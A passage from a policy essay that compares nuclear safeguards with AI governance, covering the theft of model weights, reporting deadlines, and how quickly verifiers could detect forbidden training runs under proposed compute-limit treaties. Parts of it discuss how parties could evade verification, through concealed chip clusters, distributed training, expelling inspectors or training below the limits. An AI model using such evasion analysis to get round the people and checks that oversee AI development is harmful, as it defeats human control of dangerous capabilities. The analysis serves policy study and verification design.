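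Reporting deadlines also matter much less than the detection lag in a typical espionage case. If a company takes 122 days to notice an intruder and five more to report him, the government hears after 127 days, and cutting the reporting time to one day would shorten that by only 3 per cent. But if a company detects copying within an hour, a 15-day deadline would account for nearly all of the government's delay.

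California's law has a larger gap, because it counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report it under that provision until somebody had been hurt. This is much like requiring an IAEA inspector to wait for a nuclear explosion before reporting missing plutonium. The EU's rule is better on this point because the breach itself triggers the duty to report.

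### How much would a theft matter?

A thief needs chips as well as weights, but only a few to run a single copy. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model in the example. Serving millions of customers, or running a very large number of AI agents, would take a large data centre, which a state or large company may already have. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a small group can do with a stolen model, but does not prevent the group from using it for one dangerous project. The need for chips also gives governments some leverage after a theft, since they can restrict chip sales and ask cloud companies to look out for suspicious customers.

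A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear. If the copying takes 93 days, the thief gets a model that is at least three months old, and its owner may have replaced it by then. This considerably weakens the commercial motive and makes slow theft less attractive than slow diversion of plutonium, which stays usable for decades. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon keeps that ability when a better model comes out. An intruder who stays undetected may also be able to steal the successor.

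The objection that open models trail closed ones by only a few months is harder to answer. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that Kimi K3, its strongest open model, is still behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models in certain categories. If anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model, stealing weights gives the thief only a temporary advantage. Expensive protection for weights would then delay a thief by months, and would do nothing to stop one whose needs an open model already meets.

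When a developer gives defenders early access to a model that can find security flaws, they have until open models catch up to fix those flaws, and a theft can take away most of that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding such flaws, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Conger reports that OpenAI did the same with a cybersecurity model before releasing it more widely. If someone had stolen either model during that period, attackers could have begun looking for the same flaws before the defenders had fixed them.

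## Detection time in proposed agreements on AI development

Unlike copying a stolen model, training one more powerful than any yet built occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the computation anyone may use for training, though none is in force. Under such an agreement, as in nuclear safeguards, verifiers would have to detect a forbidden training run early enough for other parties to respond before it finished.

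### How long a forbidden run takes

training time = total computation ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A chip's useful speed is lower than its advertised speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000.

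The party can start the run the day after an inspection, so the interval between inspections plus the time for evaluation and response has to be shorter than the run. If evaluation and response together take two weeks, inspectors have to visit the cluster of 10,000 chips at least every nine months and the cluster of 100,000 chips at least every two weeks. If they take two months, inspectors have to visit the smaller cluster at least every seven and a half months, and no interval is short enough for the larger one.

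Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the same speed per chip, breaking limits in this range would take:

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips (about 1 megawatt) | 10,000 chips (10 megawatts) | 100,000 chips (100 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
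| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A strict limit gives verifiers something to detect early, much as the 300 kg limit on Iran's uranium did, so the fact that it is quicker to break is not a good reason to prefer a loose one. If models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, a party with 10,000 chips that passes a limit of 10²⁴ on the third day still needs more than nine months of training to reach the dangerous level.

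Two of the proposals also cap processing speed. Miotti and colleagues would forbid runs above 10²⁷ operations and speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a party that kept to the speed cap would need more than three years to exceed the limit on total operations. Aguirre's speed cap is ten times as high, which shortens this to about four months. A party willing to break one limit may break both, but exceeding the speed cap takes more chips, which inspectors can count.

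### What the proposals say about timing

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early scheme in which chips would keep records of their work, and inspectors would check a sample of chips for signs of a forbidden training run in the previous few months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines which nuclear verification methods could be applied to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys a wider range of methods. Baker and colleagues arrange such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses how an agreement should end.

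| Proposal | What it says about timing | What it relies on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Inspectors look back over a few months | Records kept by the chips, and tracking of chip sales | Secure record-keeping, and a way to cover older chips without it |
| Baker | Verifiers must catch violators "quickly and reliably" | Mechanisms on the chips, confirmed by inspection | Affordable methods that protect secrets, and a first, limited inspection system |
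| Scher and Thiergart | Proof that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, with no period given in the summary | Inspections at first, technical monitoring later | Most of the technical methods, which need years of development |
| Baker and colleagues | Periodic checks "at a chosen frequency" | Chip features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secure versions of the first three |
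| Finke | Four months' notice of withdrawal, but no detection deadline | Mainly the cost to a violator's reputation | Agreed conditions for relaxing the limit |

Finke's four-month figure is the only firm one in the table. It is meant to give the parties time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre, not to catch violators. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve months.

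Shavit's period of a few months is short enough for the slower run in the example. Inspectors who checked the 10,000 chips every three months would find the violation with most of the training still to do. If the run used 100,000 chips, they could arrive two months after it had finished.

Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing by the amount of computation, as what thousands of chips can do over multiple months. This definition does not guarantee months for detection, because 100,000 chips could do in four and a half days what 5,000 chips do in three months.

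The layers would also detect violations at different speeds. Network taps could in principle reveal a forbidden run while it was under way, whereas a whistleblower might come forward on the first day or never. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start first because they need no new technology, but an inspection schedule could not depend on them.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart's approach resembles nuclear material accountancy. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and verifiers confirm as much of it as they can. The operator then shows that the unconfirmed hours of chip use are too few for a forbidden training run.

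At the speed assumed above, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so verifiers would have to account for more than 92 per cent of them to rule out a hidden computation of that size. With a million chips, the share rises to more than 99.2 per cent. Inspectors face the same difficulty at a large reprocessing plant. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could go undetected within the margin of error of power sensors.

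Verifiers could confirm part of the register by repeating some of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust, but no such computer exists yet. Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler method that limits the connections between chips. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still be used to answer customers' questions, because little data has to pass in or out, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

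This second method looks more promising for timely detection. It needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but not access to anyone's code. To cheat, a party would first have to rewire the building, which takes time and is hard to hide from a camera.

### What shortens the time

The countries most likely to sign such an agreement already have many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 1.12 million are in China. A tenth of the Chinese chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days if they worked together at the speed assumed above. A party without chips would need months to buy them and build a data centre, but these chips are already installed, and their owners can switch them from serving customers to training.

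A government could also do this openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting the run. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. That works against a company, but not when the violator is the government that controls the power. Some proposals would let the parties halt each other's chips remotely by withholding a digital key. Without such a mechanism, the response would depend on diplomacy, sanctions or force, and governments have usually needed many months to agree on those, which would be too long against 100,000 chips. Even for enforcement within one country, Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* says action would have to come within "weeks or months".

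Stored weights shorten the time further, much as a stock of enriched uranium shortens a nuclear breakout. If a party already has a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it can reach 10²⁶ with a tenth of the work, which 10,000 chips can do in 29 days. A party that steals the weights skips the same work. Stopping a run halfway is only a partial success, because the party can save the half-trained model and resume training later.

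One of the proposals, by Scher and colleagues, addresses this by separately limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. A hundred chips could exceed that limit in 29 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Verifiers would therefore be unlikely to find a hidden violation. They also could not be sure of removing the stored weights, since other copies might exist.

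Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to push limits down but give no yearly rate. The rate matters enormously over the life of a treaty, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a party has 10,000 chips:

| Computation needed halves every | Training time now | After 2 years | After 5 years |
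|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 290 days | 145 days | 51 days |
| 12 months | 290 days | 72 days | 9 days |
| 6 months | 290 days | 18 days | 7 hours |

Faster chips would shorten these times again.

### Can there be a significant quantity of computing?

The IAEA can still use the significant quantity (SQ) it set for plutonium in the 1970s because the physical properties of plutonium do not change. People disagree about whether 8 kg is too high, but they do not expect the right figure to halve every year or two. Computing has no known equivalent of a critical mass.

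If a treaty fixes its limit at 10²⁶ operations and algorithms improve, exceeding the limit takes as long as before, but a party can train the dangerous model without exceeding it. Finke makes this point about any limit on computation, even one set below what developers commonly use. Albert Wohlstetter had the same worry about states that got most of the way to building a bomb without violating safeguards.

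Baker suggests lowering the limit as algorithms improve. The parties would have to leave a margin for the time between revisions. If they revised the limit every two years and the computation needed fell by half every year, they would have to start at a quarter of the dangerous amount, or at a sixteenth if it fell by half every six months. A lower limit also covers more companies and laboratories, and smaller buildings.

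Baker and colleagues think nobody can indefinitely prevent violations that require only a fixed amount of computation. In their scheme, verification follows the most advanced development as it grows, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is more realistic, but it gives up on keeping an ability out of reach permanently. They say governments could gain time by restricting chip production and large experiments on algorithms, though this would have considerable drawbacks. Small experiments would be much harder to police.

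An agreement could therefore define a significant quantity of computing only as a temporary figure, with a set date for revising it. The figure would also be less certain than the nuclear significant quantity, because the parties would have to forecast future research.

### Visible buildings and invisible abilities

The best argument that verifiers would notice in time is that the equipment is large. A cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling units, which are unusual for the size of the building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling units for a 1,000-chip cluster look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

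A hard-to-find cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years to break a limit near 10²⁶ operations, which gives verifiers time to detect it. If the limit has to fall to 10²⁴, the same cluster would need 29 days. Distributed training could reduce verifiers' time even before the limit falls, because a party might link several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

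Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and one makes the lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million have no identifiable owner, and say they cannot rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, but they think it would be difficult to hide because it would draw as much power as a small town.

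Baker's review of nuclear verification is somewhat encouraging because the strongest systems had no known major failures, although they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret plants several times, and governments improved verification afterwards.

The opposing argument is that computation is the wrong thing for inspectors to count, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors could correctly report that nobody had exceeded the limit while a party trained a dangerous model below it. Testing the models directly would be better, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still in its early stages, and a party can test only the models it knows about.

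For the next few years, the first argument seems stronger for a country that has few chips and wants to train a large model in secret. It is much weaker for the leading AI powers, which would enter an agreement with advanced models and large numbers of chips. Their position would be closer to Iran's in 2025 than to the one the 2015 deal put Iran in.

### The time needed to gain an advantage

A party that breaks a limit does not necessarily gain much on the day its run ends. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead measures how long a country that cheats would need to catch up with its rival. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development and the weaker one, six months behind, secretly resumes. The leader must detect this and restart its own programme before being overtaken:

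detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the leader's six-month lead because the follower makes most of its initial progress by copying the leader's existing advances, and has less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which cuts the catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower started cheating after one year and the leader noticed ten months later, detection would meet a one-year deadline but come more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

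Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough at the start, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. As the catch-up time falls, the same deterrence requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a pause of five years.

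These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, treat even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, and assume that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting took two months, the agreement in Gan's example would stop being worthwhile before the end of its first year. The general conclusion is more reliable than the dates, since a growing stock of chips shortens the time available even if everyone complies. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production, which would slow the decline in available time but would not stop algorithms from improving.
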